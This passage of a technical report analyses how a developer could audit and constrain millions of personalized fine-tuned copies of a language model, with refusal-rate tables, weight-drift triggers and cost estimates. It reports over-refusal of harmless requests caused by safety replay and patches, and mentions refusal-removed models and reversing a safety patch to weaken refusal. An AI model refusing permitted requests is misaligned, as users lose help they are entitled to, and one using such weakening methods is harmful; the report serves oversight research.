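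An auditor shouldn't use H alone to judge the danger. If all copies share one flaw that affects 1% of inputs, H is 100. If the flaw affects only 0.1% of inputs, H rises to 1,000, even though the copies fail a tenth as often. The share of copies that fail on the worst inputs is easier to interpret.

Whether retraining helps depends on the cause of the shared failure. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes failures caused by the training data from failures caused by the randomness of training. Retraining with new seeds can help with failures caused by randomness. But if the shared data contain nobody from a small group, every model trained on them may fail that group, however many times the developer retrains. In a fleet, a copy might escape such a failure if its user supplies the missing data, but other copies would still have it.

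Models from different developers also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on another, they did so 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even after the researchers accounted for a shared developer or architecture. These are errors of knowledge, not refusal, but they matter for the choice of judge. A model used as a judge overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same family, so an auditor should avoid using the fleet's own base as the judge.

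How much monoculture a researcher finds depends partly on the baseline. Two models may agree because both answer the easy questions correctly and miss the hard ones. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalyzed data from similar leaderboards with a baseline that accounts for the difficulty of each question. Most of the apparent excess correlation shrank sharply, and some became slightly negative. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement.

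However, the difficulty estimates come from the models under study. When Jo and colleagues analyzed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed almost uncorrelated because questions they all got wrong counted as hard. The correlation reappeared as the researchers added other companies' models. An auditor who compared a fleet's copies only with one another could likewise mistake a flaw in the base model for a difficult prompt.

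Users suffer the same mass failure whether a prompt is hard for every model or only for copies of their base, so an auditor measuring that risk should count all the shared variation, as Eckhardt and Lee do. The choice of baseline matters more for repair. If outside models refuse a harmful request that nearly every copy fulfills, the base probably has a flaw that its developer can fix. If the outside models also comply, the developer may need a separate safeguard.

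The pilot described earlier could provide the missing measurement for personalized copies. All 300 copies answer the same 440 harmful requests, so the developer could calculate how closely the profiles of different users' copies correlate. A correlation near 0.98 would mean personal data separates copies no more than reordering the safety examples did in Chang and colleagues' experiment, while one near 0.8 would mean it separates them about as much as a new pretraining run. The developer would also have to give the requests to several models from other companies to get a useful baseline.

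## Limiting how far copies move and when to audit again

A developer could learn more about the copies from an audit of the base model if training couldn't change them so much. The developer can restrict the training, alter each adapter afterwards or add the same safety patch to every copy. It also has to decide when to re-audit a copy that keeps learning.

### Safety examples in every user's training

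The simplest restriction is to add examples of safe behavior to each user's data. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and it then complied with 95.4% of 520 harmful requests. When they trained it on the same harmful examples plus 100 safe ones, it complied with 0.2%, the same rate as before training.

A copy that learns every week needs the safety examples every week, a practice called replay. In the three-task experiment described earlier, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado mixed the same 500 safety examples into the 5,000 examples for each task. Of the 500, 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal, and 150 paired a harmless request that resembled an attack with a helpful answer. Training minimized

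L = L_task + b × L_answers + a × L_base

L_task is the usual loss on the task, and L_answers is the same kind of loss on the written safe answers. L_base is the average squared difference between the copy's logits and the base model's on the safety examples. Logits are the scores a model converts into next-token probabilities. The next table compares results without replay (a = b = 0) and with both kinds of replay (a = b = 1), averaged over all six orders of the three tasks.

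| Model and training | Harmful requests fulfilled | Harmless requests refused, hard set | Harmless requests refused, easier set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, before training | 52.1% | 13.0% | 4.8% |
| Mistral-7B, no replay | 68.7% | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| Mistral-7B, both kinds | 7.4% | 61.5% | 18.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, before training | 5.8% | 72.4% | 4.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, no replay | 33.5% | 12.3% | 4.1% |
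| Llama-3-8B, both kinds | 1.1% | 72.3% | 10.4% |

Replay also made the results more consistent, which matters in a fleet where every user's data arrive in a different order. Without replay, Llama's final compliance ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% depending on task order. With both kinds of replay, it ranged from 0.8% to 2.1%. The models learned the tasks about equally well with or without replay.

The drawback is over-refusal, meaning refusal of harmless requests. Mistral ended up refusing 61.5% of the hard set, which consists of harmless requests that look dangerous. Using equal numbers of harmful and harmless safety examples lowered that rate by 11 to 15 percentage points in the two task orders tested, but raised compliance with harmful requests by 1 to 6 points.

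The best setting depends on what the developer wants to claim. A developer who wants to claim that copies behave like the audited base can reasonably match only the base model's logits. In the earlier comparison, this kept Mistral's harmful compliance close to its original rate, so it also preserved the base model's faults. Refusal of the hard harmless requests rose only to 18.1%. Training only on written safe answers nearly eliminated harmful compliance but raised that refusal rate to 66.4%, making the model noticeably different from the base.

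The experiment used fixed lists of requests, automated judges and no attacks designed to defeat the training. Personal datasets are also smaller than the experiment's. If a user supplies only 200 messages, 500 safety examples make up 71% of the training data, and over-refusal might be worse. Safety examples may also fail to prevent harms they don't cover, as happened with the simulated therapy users described earlier.

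### Projecting or shrinking the weight difference

A developer can also edit an adapter after training. Safe LoRA, a method from 2024, starts with V, the difference between a matrix in the instruction-tuned model and the same matrix before instruction tuning. It then builds

P = VVᵀ/‖V‖_F

where ‖V‖_F is the Frobenius norm. Multiplying an adapter's weight difference by P keeps mainly the part that lies along the directions in which instruction and safety training had moved the weights. If the result PΔW points in a very different direction from ΔW, the method replaces ΔW with PΔW. Otherwise it leaves ΔW alone.

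Ruellan and Benavides-Prado applied this method to their models trained without replay. On Llama, average harmful compliance fell from 38.3% to 20.3%, but refusal of the hard harmless requests rose from 11.1% to 43.7%. On Mistral, harmful compliance rose slightly, from 69.6% to 72.4%. When they changed the setting so that the method replaced every weight difference, compliance in one task order fell from 77.5% to 50.4%, close to the original model's 52.1%. They didn't tune the setting for each model, so a careful developer might get better results. They also didn't measure how well the edited models still performed their tasks.

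A cap on size is simpler. If ‖ΔW‖_F exceeds a limit c, the developer multiplies ΔW by c/‖ΔW‖_F. An adapter 50% over the limit shrinks to two-thirds of its original size, which weakens what the copy learned about its user along with any harmful change. The cap limits how far a copy can move but not in which direction, so training on data that consistently weaken refusal could still move the copy the full distance c toward refusing less.

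### One patch for every copy

The Safety Direction Adapter from Han and Takahashi requires no training. In each layer of the base model, the developer finds the harmful-minus-harmless difference in activations, as for the refusal direction, and scales it to length one to get v. The patch for a matrix W of the base model is

ΔW_patch = λv(vᵀW)

For an input x, the patch adds λ times the part of the base model's output Wx that lies along v. In the main version, λ was 0.2 for small models and 0.4 for larger ones, and the patch changed two matrices per layer. The patch has rank one, so the developer can store it as a small adapter and add it to every copy of the same base.

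The next table shows the average change in scores out of 100 when Han and Takahashi added the patch to 20 public models. A positive number is an improvement, and a lower acceptance score means the model refuses more harmless requests.

| Base model | Models patched | Safety | Cybersecurity | Acceptance of harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
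| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4 | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 |

The patch lowered the average of the four scores for seven of the 20 models. Three were small Llama models: Vikhr-Instruct (−1.8 points), CyberXP (−1.1) and a programming model called code-instruct (−2.0). The other four were larger models: NVIDIA's Nemotron safety guard (−2.8), two models with refusal deliberately removed (−0.8 and −2.3) and CodeForged (−2.8), where some of the patch didn't fit the model's matrices. Vikhr, CyberXP and Nemotron had scored higher than their base models before the patch, so they had less to recover.

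The choice of harmless prompts explains some of the damage. In the main version, the prompts came partly from tests of over-refusal and general ability, so subtracting their average may have pushed models away from good behavior on those tests. Replacing the prompts with ordinary Alpaca instructions changed Vikhr's overall result from −1.8 to +0.5.

The size of the safety gain is uncertain. Three language models judged each response, and the majority decided. On the small Llama models, the measured change would have been −0.1 points with either of two judges alone, but a gain of 12.1 points with only the third. The researchers also built the patch from one set of prompts and tested it on another from the same benchmarks, so it may help less with other kinds of request.

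### Whether a small weight change guarantees safe behavior

If every copy within a certain distance of the base were safe, the developer could check distances instead of behavior. Peng and colleagues found what looks like such a region, which they called a "safety basin." They moved the weights of four open models in random directions and measured compliance with 80 harmful requests. Compliance stayed low near the original weights, then rose abruptly beyond a certain distance.

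*AsFT* (2025) defines the basin formally. Let S(θ) be the share of attacks that succeed on a model with weights θ, and let d₁ and d₂ be two random directions, suitably scaled. The basin is the set of pairs (α, β) within chosen limits for which

S(θ + αd₁ + βd₂) ≤ S_threshold

This definition covers only random directions, but training moves the weights in particular ones. According to Peng and colleagues, the typical cosine between two random directions in n dimensions is √(2/(πn)), or about 0.00001 for seven billion weights. A random move half as large as the weights themselves would typically shift them by only about 0.0005% of their size along any one harmful direction. Fine-tuning that changed the weights by 0.2% along that direction would go about 400 times as far. The basin shows that models tolerate random noise, but fine-tuned copies within the same distance may still be unsafe.

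Distance is a poor guide to safety in public models too. Han and Takahashi measured how much fine-tuning had changed one matrix in a middle layer. Among the Llama-3.2-1B models, one that changed by 1.3% lost 5.7 safety points, while another that changed by 2.4% gained 6.2. A larger Llama model trained to solve programming problems changed by 0.2% and lost 8.0 points on the average of all four scores. One adapter made to remove refusal showed no change in that matrix because it altered only later layers. A developer that caps or tracks weight changes should therefore include every layer.

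The size of a weight difference gives only a very loose bound on how much a model's output can change. A weight difference ΔW changes its own layer's output by at most σ₁‖x‖, where σ₁ is the largest singular value of ΔW and x is the layer's input. Later layers can enlarge that change. If 31 of them could each enlarge it by a factor of 1.5, the bound would be multiplied by 1.5³¹, or about 290,000.

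A limit on the change in outputs would be more useful. Suppose that, for every possible text, each of a copy's logits is within ε of the base model's. At temperature 1, no token's probability can then rise by more than a factor of e^(2ε). For responses of up to T tokens, the failure rates satisfy

f_copy ≤ e^(2εT) × f_base

For 200-token responses, an ε of 0.001 would limit the copy's failure rate to 1.5 times the base model's, but an ε of 0.01 would allow up to 55 times the base model's rate. Matching the base model's logits during replay tends to reduce the difference on the safety examples, but it doesn't guarantee anything about other text, so the developer still has to test the copy's behavior.

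### When a copy needs a new audit

Safety can decline even when a model keeps training on the same subject. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained both models on three successive batches of code, about 5,000 examples in total, harmful compliance rose by 17.5 percentage points for Mistral and 22.9 for Llama. The decline can also come early. In one task order, Llama's harmful compliance rose from 5.8% to 30.4% after the first task, stayed there after the second and reached 43.3% after the third. A developer that audits only once a year could leave most of such a decline undetected for months.

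Instead of relying only on the calendar, the developer can set four triggers.

**Cumulative weight change.** The developer compares the copy's current weight difference with the one it had at its last audit:

D = ‖ΔW_now − ΔW_audit‖_F/‖W₀‖_F

where W₀ is the base model's matrix. To cover the whole model, the developer adds up the squared norms over all matrices before taking square roots. Comparing only with last week's weights would miss slow drift. If a copy changes by 0.1% every week, it will have moved 5.2% after a year if every change points the same way, and about 0.7% if the changes are unrelated. The developer has to compare the products BA, because different A and B matrices can give the same weight difference.

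The developer checks whether the copy's screening score has changed since the last audit. Retraining some copies on the same data with new seeds shows how much the score varies by chance. This matters because, on one 7B model described earlier, the seed affected a weight statistic more than a backdoor did.

When the developer releases a new version of the base model, the old base audit no longer applies, and adapters trained for the old base may behave differently on the new one. The developer has to audit the new base and treat every copy as unaudited. The developer should do the same after a new safety patch, since that also changes every copy.

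One credible **user report** is enough reason to test the reported copy and, as with a newly discovered jailbreak, to check whether other copies have the same flaw. But people who want an unsafe copy will rarely report it.

### How many copies return each day

Suppose the developer retrains all 1,000,000 copies once a week, spread evenly over the days, and audits a copy again when its D reaches 1%. Suppose also that the 900,000 ordinary users' copies change by 0.1% a week and the 100,000 heavy users' copies by 0.25%.

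If each week's change is unrelated to the others, D grows with the square root of time. An ordinary copy reaches 1% after (1/0.1)² = 100 weeks, and a heavy user's copy after (1/0.25)² = 16 weeks. Once the copies are at different stages, the number that return each day is

900,000/700 + 100,000/112 = 1,286 + 893, or about 2,200

If every change points the same way, the intervals are only 10 and 4 weeks.

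| Limit on D | Unrelated weekly changes | Changes in one direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 2,200 copies a day | about 16,400 |
| 0.5% | about 8,700 | about 32,900 |

The developer should therefore measure how real copies move before choosing a limit. It should also stagger the copies' start dates. Otherwise all 900,000 ordinary copies would reach the limit in the same week, at a rate of about 129,000 a day.

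The other triggers for a new audit add to the total. About 143,000 copies get new weights each day. If chance variation in the screening score follows a bell curve, a rule that flags any rise of more than three standard deviations would send about 190 of them back for another audit by chance. If one user in 10,000 reports a problem each day, those reports would add 100 copies a day. A new version of the base model would mean auditing the whole fleet again, or about 33,000 copies a day if the developer spread the audits over a month.

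The weight trigger would be slow to catch a copy that became unsafe without moving unusually far. With unrelated changes and a 1% limit, a copy that became unsafe at a random point in its 100-week cycle would go 50 weeks on average before its next audit. Auditing a random sample of 29,500 copies each month would add about 980 audits a day and show whether unsafe copies were becoming common, but the sample would include only a few of them. The pilot could test whether D predicts a change in failure rate. If it doesn't, the developer should rely more on the screening score and random samples.

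### When every copy has the same remedy

A shared restriction can make copies safer on average while giving them all the same weakness. With a common patch, copy i has weights W₀ + ΔWᵢ + ΔW_patch, the sum of the base weights, its own personalization and the patch. If the patch makes the base model mishandle a certain kind of request, it will probably do the same to many of the copies. A shared set of safety examples can also leave the same gap in every copy.

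Over-refusal is the clearest example. If a million users of the Mistral model each sent one request a week like those in the hard harmless set, the rise in refusals from 13.0% to 61.5% would mean about 485,000 more wrongful refusals a week. A nurse asking about overdoses would face this higher refusal rate whatever their own copy had learned.

Shared remedies may also protect against some harmful requests better than others. Llama with both kinds of replay complied with fewer harmful requests than the original model on the main test, but with slightly more on another set (4.7% against 4.1%). A developer that used only the main test would conclude that every copy had become safer.

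The patch file is also a security risk. Han and Takahashi warn that someone who obtained it could reverse its sign and use it to weaken refusal. Users who use their copies only through the developer's service couldn't do this, but an intruder with access to the adapters could.

Before adding a patch to the whole fleet, the developer should test it on the base model and a random sample of copies, using both harmless and harmful requests. It could then release the patch to 1% of users first, so that a flaw the tests missed would affect 10,000 copies instead of a million. Keeping the patch as a separate adapter would let the developer remove it without retraining anyone's copy.

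## What the audit costs as the fleet grows

Whether a larger fleet needs a larger audit depends on what the developer wants to claim. The next table uses the formulas for a random sample and assumes perfect tests. Each entry is the number of sampled copies that must all pass to support the claim with 95% confidence.

| Copies in the fleet | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 unsafe | Fewer than 100 unsafe | None unsafe |
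|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 29,500 | 29,500 | 950,000 |
| 10 million | 29,900 | 295,000 | 9.5 million |
| 100 million | 30,000 | 2.95 million | 95 million |

Showing that the share of unsafe copies is below a given limit takes almost the same number of tests as the fleet grows. Showing that a fleet of N copies contains no more than K unsafe ones takes about 3N/K tests. For K = 100, that means testing about 3% of a million copies and about 3% of any copies added later. Showing that no copy is unsafe requires testing almost all of them, whatever the size of the fleet.

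Checking a limit on prevalence therefore takes less work per user as the fleet grows, but the same limit allows more unsafe copies. A limit of one in 10,000 allows 100 unsafe copies in a fleet of a million and 10,000 in a fleet of 100 million. That increase may be acceptable for bad financial advice, because each user's own risk stays the same. It is harder to accept for help with weapons, because the danger to everyone else depends on how many people have a copy that will comply.

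### The price of one audit

Egler and colleagues report that an audit by their agent took about 24 turns over several minutes and cost about $1. At that price, auditing 1,000,000 copies once would cost about $1 million, and auditing them daily would cost about $365 million a year. If each audit takes five minutes, the daily audits would need about 3,500 agents running around the clock.

Few developers would need daily audits. Auditing every copy after each weekly retraining would cost $52 million a year. Auditing only the copies whose weights have moved by 1% since their last audit would cost between $0.8 million and $6 million a year, depending on whether the weekly changes point in the same direction.

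The $1 audit used only the training data and questions to both models, so its sensitivity was 20.3%, compared with 56.2% for the full set of tools. To support a limit of 1 in 10,000, the developer needs about 147,600 of the $1 audits but only 53,300 with the full set. The full set is cheaper overall if it costs less than about $2.77 per audit. Egler and colleagues report that extra tools raise the cost, but not by how much. If an audit with the full set cost $2, the sample would cost $107,000 instead of $148,000 and produce about 530 false alarms instead of 1,480.

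Pooling ten $1 audits costs at least $10 per copy. Pooling detected 49.4% of the altered models with no false alarms, so supporting the same claim would require auditing about 60,600 copies and cost about $606,000. It would save money over single $1 audits only if investigating a false alarm cost more than about $310.

### When the audit costs more than the copy

A $1 audit added little to the cost of the models that Egler and colleagues fine-tuned, because the average training job on OpenAI's service cost $120. A personal adapter for an open model can cost far less to train.

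Providers usually charge by the token. Together AI's *Fine-Tuning Pricing* (2025) gives this formula for the number of tokens billed:

(passes through the training data × training tokens) + (evaluations × validation tokens)

If a user supplies 1,000 messages of 300 tokens each and the developer trains on them three times with no validation data, the developer pays for 900,000 tokens. The next table applies the prices in Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing*, which covers a service for training adapters.

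| Base model | Training price per million tokens | Cost of one adapter | A $1 audit as a share of that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | $0.44 | $0.40 | 253% |
| Inkling 2 Small | $1.50 | $1.35 | 74% |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | $32.00 | $28.80 | 3.5% |

With the smallest of these models, the audit costs two and a half times as much as the training. A developer that retrained a million such copies every week would spend about $21 million a year on training and $52 million on audits. If the product has thin margins, that expense could decide whether the developer audits every copy. With a very large base model, the audit is again cheap relative to training, but only because each adapter is so expensive to train.

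### Fixed lists of prompts

Running a fixed list of harmful requests is cheaper than sending an agent. Suppose each prompt has 300 tokens, including the user's context, and each answer has 200. Suppose the judge is Inkling 2 Small, which takes in 700 tokens and produces ten. At Thinking Machines' prices, each prompt costs about $0.0004 for a copy of Qwen3-8B, and the judge accounts for 55% of that. Qi and colleagues' 330 instructions would cost $0.13 per copy, or about $130,000 for the whole fleet. For Kimi-K3.1-Pro, they would cost about $2.30 per copy.

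An agent that could only run this list detected 19.4% of the altered models, almost as many as the $1 agent (20.3%). A developer with little money should therefore probably start with the list, despite the blind spots described earlier.

At the same prices, training the 300 copies for the pilot would cost about $120, and running 440 requests through each of them four times would cost about $210. Recruiting 150 users who are willing to share their data would probably cost more than the computing.

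### What a shorter list misses

The developer could save more by shortening the list. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on benchmark compression, which estimates a model's full score from part of a test. On several widely used benchmarks, a subset with fewer than 20% of the questions gave results close to those of the full set. *Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) used 0.25% of the questions on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of tests of general ability, and predicted the full scores with a mean absolute error of 3.2%.

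An error of that size matters little when a model answers 70% of questions correctly, but a great deal when the auditor wants to know whether a failure rate is above or below 1%. The next table gives the probability that a list of randomly chosen prompts exposes at least one failure, and the cost of running the list on a million copies of Qwen3-8B.

| Copy's failure rate on harmful requests | 20 prompts | 100 prompts | 440 prompts |
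|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 10% | 88% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 36% |
| **Cost for the fleet** | **$8,000** | **$40,000** | **$175,000** |

Twenty prompts are plenty for finding copies whose owners have removed refusal completely, but they will usually miss copies that fail on one in 100 harmful requests. Ling and colleagues likewise conclude that no single degree of compression is safe for every benchmark, because the number of questions needed depends on the size of the difference that matters.

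The developer's choice of prompts can add another blind spot. Many compression methods use earlier models' answers, which the pilot could supply, to find the most informative questions. But if all 300 pilot copies refused every question about poisons, a method that keeps only the questions on which copies differ would drop the whole subject. With that short list, the developer would miss a later copy whose only change was that it stopped refusing those questions.

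Random selection avoids this bias and seems to lose little accuracy. Ling and colleagues report that it can remain competitive with more complex methods, particularly when new models differ greatly from earlier ones. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) tests a method called BestRand, which performed best relative to other methods when only a few models had already taken the full test.

Stopping tests early saves less in a fleet than elsewhere. According to Ling and colleagues, early stopping works well for clear cases, while close ones may need almost the full test. A copy that fails repeatedly is a clear case, but nearly all the copies are safe, and showing that a safe copy's failure rate is below 1% still takes 299 prompts without a failure. A developer could instead start with a short test and use the time saved to repeat some of the prompts. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden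 Failure Discovery* (2026) studies how to rank prompts that showed no failure in a brief first test, so that the extra attempts go to those most likely to produce one when repeated.

### Measuring very rare failures

For some harms, the limit must be far below 1%, and ordinary sampling then becomes too expensive even for one copy. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million takes about 10 million samples. At $0.0004 per sample, that costs about $4,000 per copy.

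Their method reduces that number by importance sampling, which samples more often from the inputs that cause most of the failures. They tested it on math problems, where errors were highly concentrated. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of one model's errors occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. At best, the method needed 156 times fewer samples than uniform sampling. A saving that large would reduce the cost to about $26 per copy, which is reasonable for a few suspicious copies but would come to $26 million for the fleet. Failures to refuse may also be less concentrated than errors in arithmetic.

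Another method makes the failure more common and then extrapolates back. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, start with a base model M and a version N that safety fine-tuning has made less likely to fail. For each possible next token u after the text h, they calculate how much the fine-tuning lowered its log-probability:

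d(u | h) = log p_M(u | h) − log p_N(u | h)

They then sample from an altered model with

log p_α(u | h) = log p_M(u | h) + α d(u | h) − log Z_α(h)

where Z_α(h) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model, and setting it to 0 gives the base. Positive values go past the base in the opposite direction from the fine-tuning, which makes the failure more frequent. In one example, the altered model wrote a comparison of passwords that could leak information in 124 of 1,024 responses at α = 4.5. The token probabilities of those 124 failures show how quickly the logarithm of the failure rate changes with α, and the method follows that slope back down to 0 and −1.

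Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. Estimating rates near 1 in 100,000 took up to about 1,000 labeled responses, plus a scan that needs little compute and no labels, while direct measurement can take hundreds of thousands of labeled responses. The method is hard to apply to a fleet because it measures one specified failure on given prompts and relies on fine-tuning that made that failure rarer, whereas personalization may make failures more common. A developer could try exaggerating the personalization instead of reversing it, but would have to check that the extrapolation still worked.

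### Weight screens and false alarms

Running a weight screen on a million adapters costs about $14, assuming a processor core costs $0.05 an hour and each adapter takes one second, the upper end for Lelle's statistic. Keeping the adapters available for rechecking adds a storage cost proportional to the number of users, and Allouah and colleagues estimate that rechecking adds seconds to each update.

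The expensive part is auditing the copies that the screen flags. At a false positive rate of 1%, the screen would send about 10,000 safe copies to be audited, which would cost about $20,000 at $2 per audit. At 5.8%, the highest rate consistent with the published test of 50 benign adapters, the cost would be about $116,000.

Human review can cost more than the computing. Suppose a reviewer takes half an hour per copy and costs $100 an hour. If an agent with a 1% false positive rate audits the whole fleet, its roughly 10,000 false alarms will cost $500,000 to review. If the agent audits the fleet every day, the developer needs about 625 full-time reviewers. Each false alarm may also lead a stranger to read an innocent user's messages.

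An automatic confirmation test removes most of this expense. Running 299 more prompts on each flagged copy costs about $0.12 per copy, or $1,200 for all 10,000. If the test wrongly confirms 1% of the safe copies, people have to review only about 100 false alarms, and the cost of review falls from $500,000 to $5,000.

### Three budgets

The final table compares three plans for a fleet whose copies all get new weights every week. It assumes that an audit with all the tools costs $2 and detects 56.2% of unsafe copies, that a confirmation test keeps 90% of those detections, and that each human review costs $50. The second plan also uses the hypothetical weight screen from the two-phase audit, which is assumed to flag 80% of unsafe copies and 1% of safe ones.

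Even the largest budget can't rule out unsafe copies. If 100 copies were unsafe, one full pass would find about 51 of them. If a full pass found none, there could still be up to four, because the pass would miss all four about 6% of the time. If the agent detected only 30% of copies made unsafe by ordinary personal data, that limit would rise to nine.

| Plan | Cost for 1 million copies | Cost for 10 million copies | Claim, with 95% confidence where it sets a limit |
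|---|---|---|---|
| Audit one random sample of 59,200 copies | $120,000 once | $120,000 once | On the sampling date, fewer than 1 in 10,000 copies were unsafe, if the audit confirms none |
| Audit a new sample every month, screen all new weights and audit the flagged copies | $2.5 million a year | $12 million a year | The same limit every month, and each screening pass finds about 40% of the unsafe copies |
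| Audit every copy after each weekly retraining | $104 million a year | $1.04 billion a year | No more than four copies in the whole fleet are unsafe, if that week's audit confirms none |
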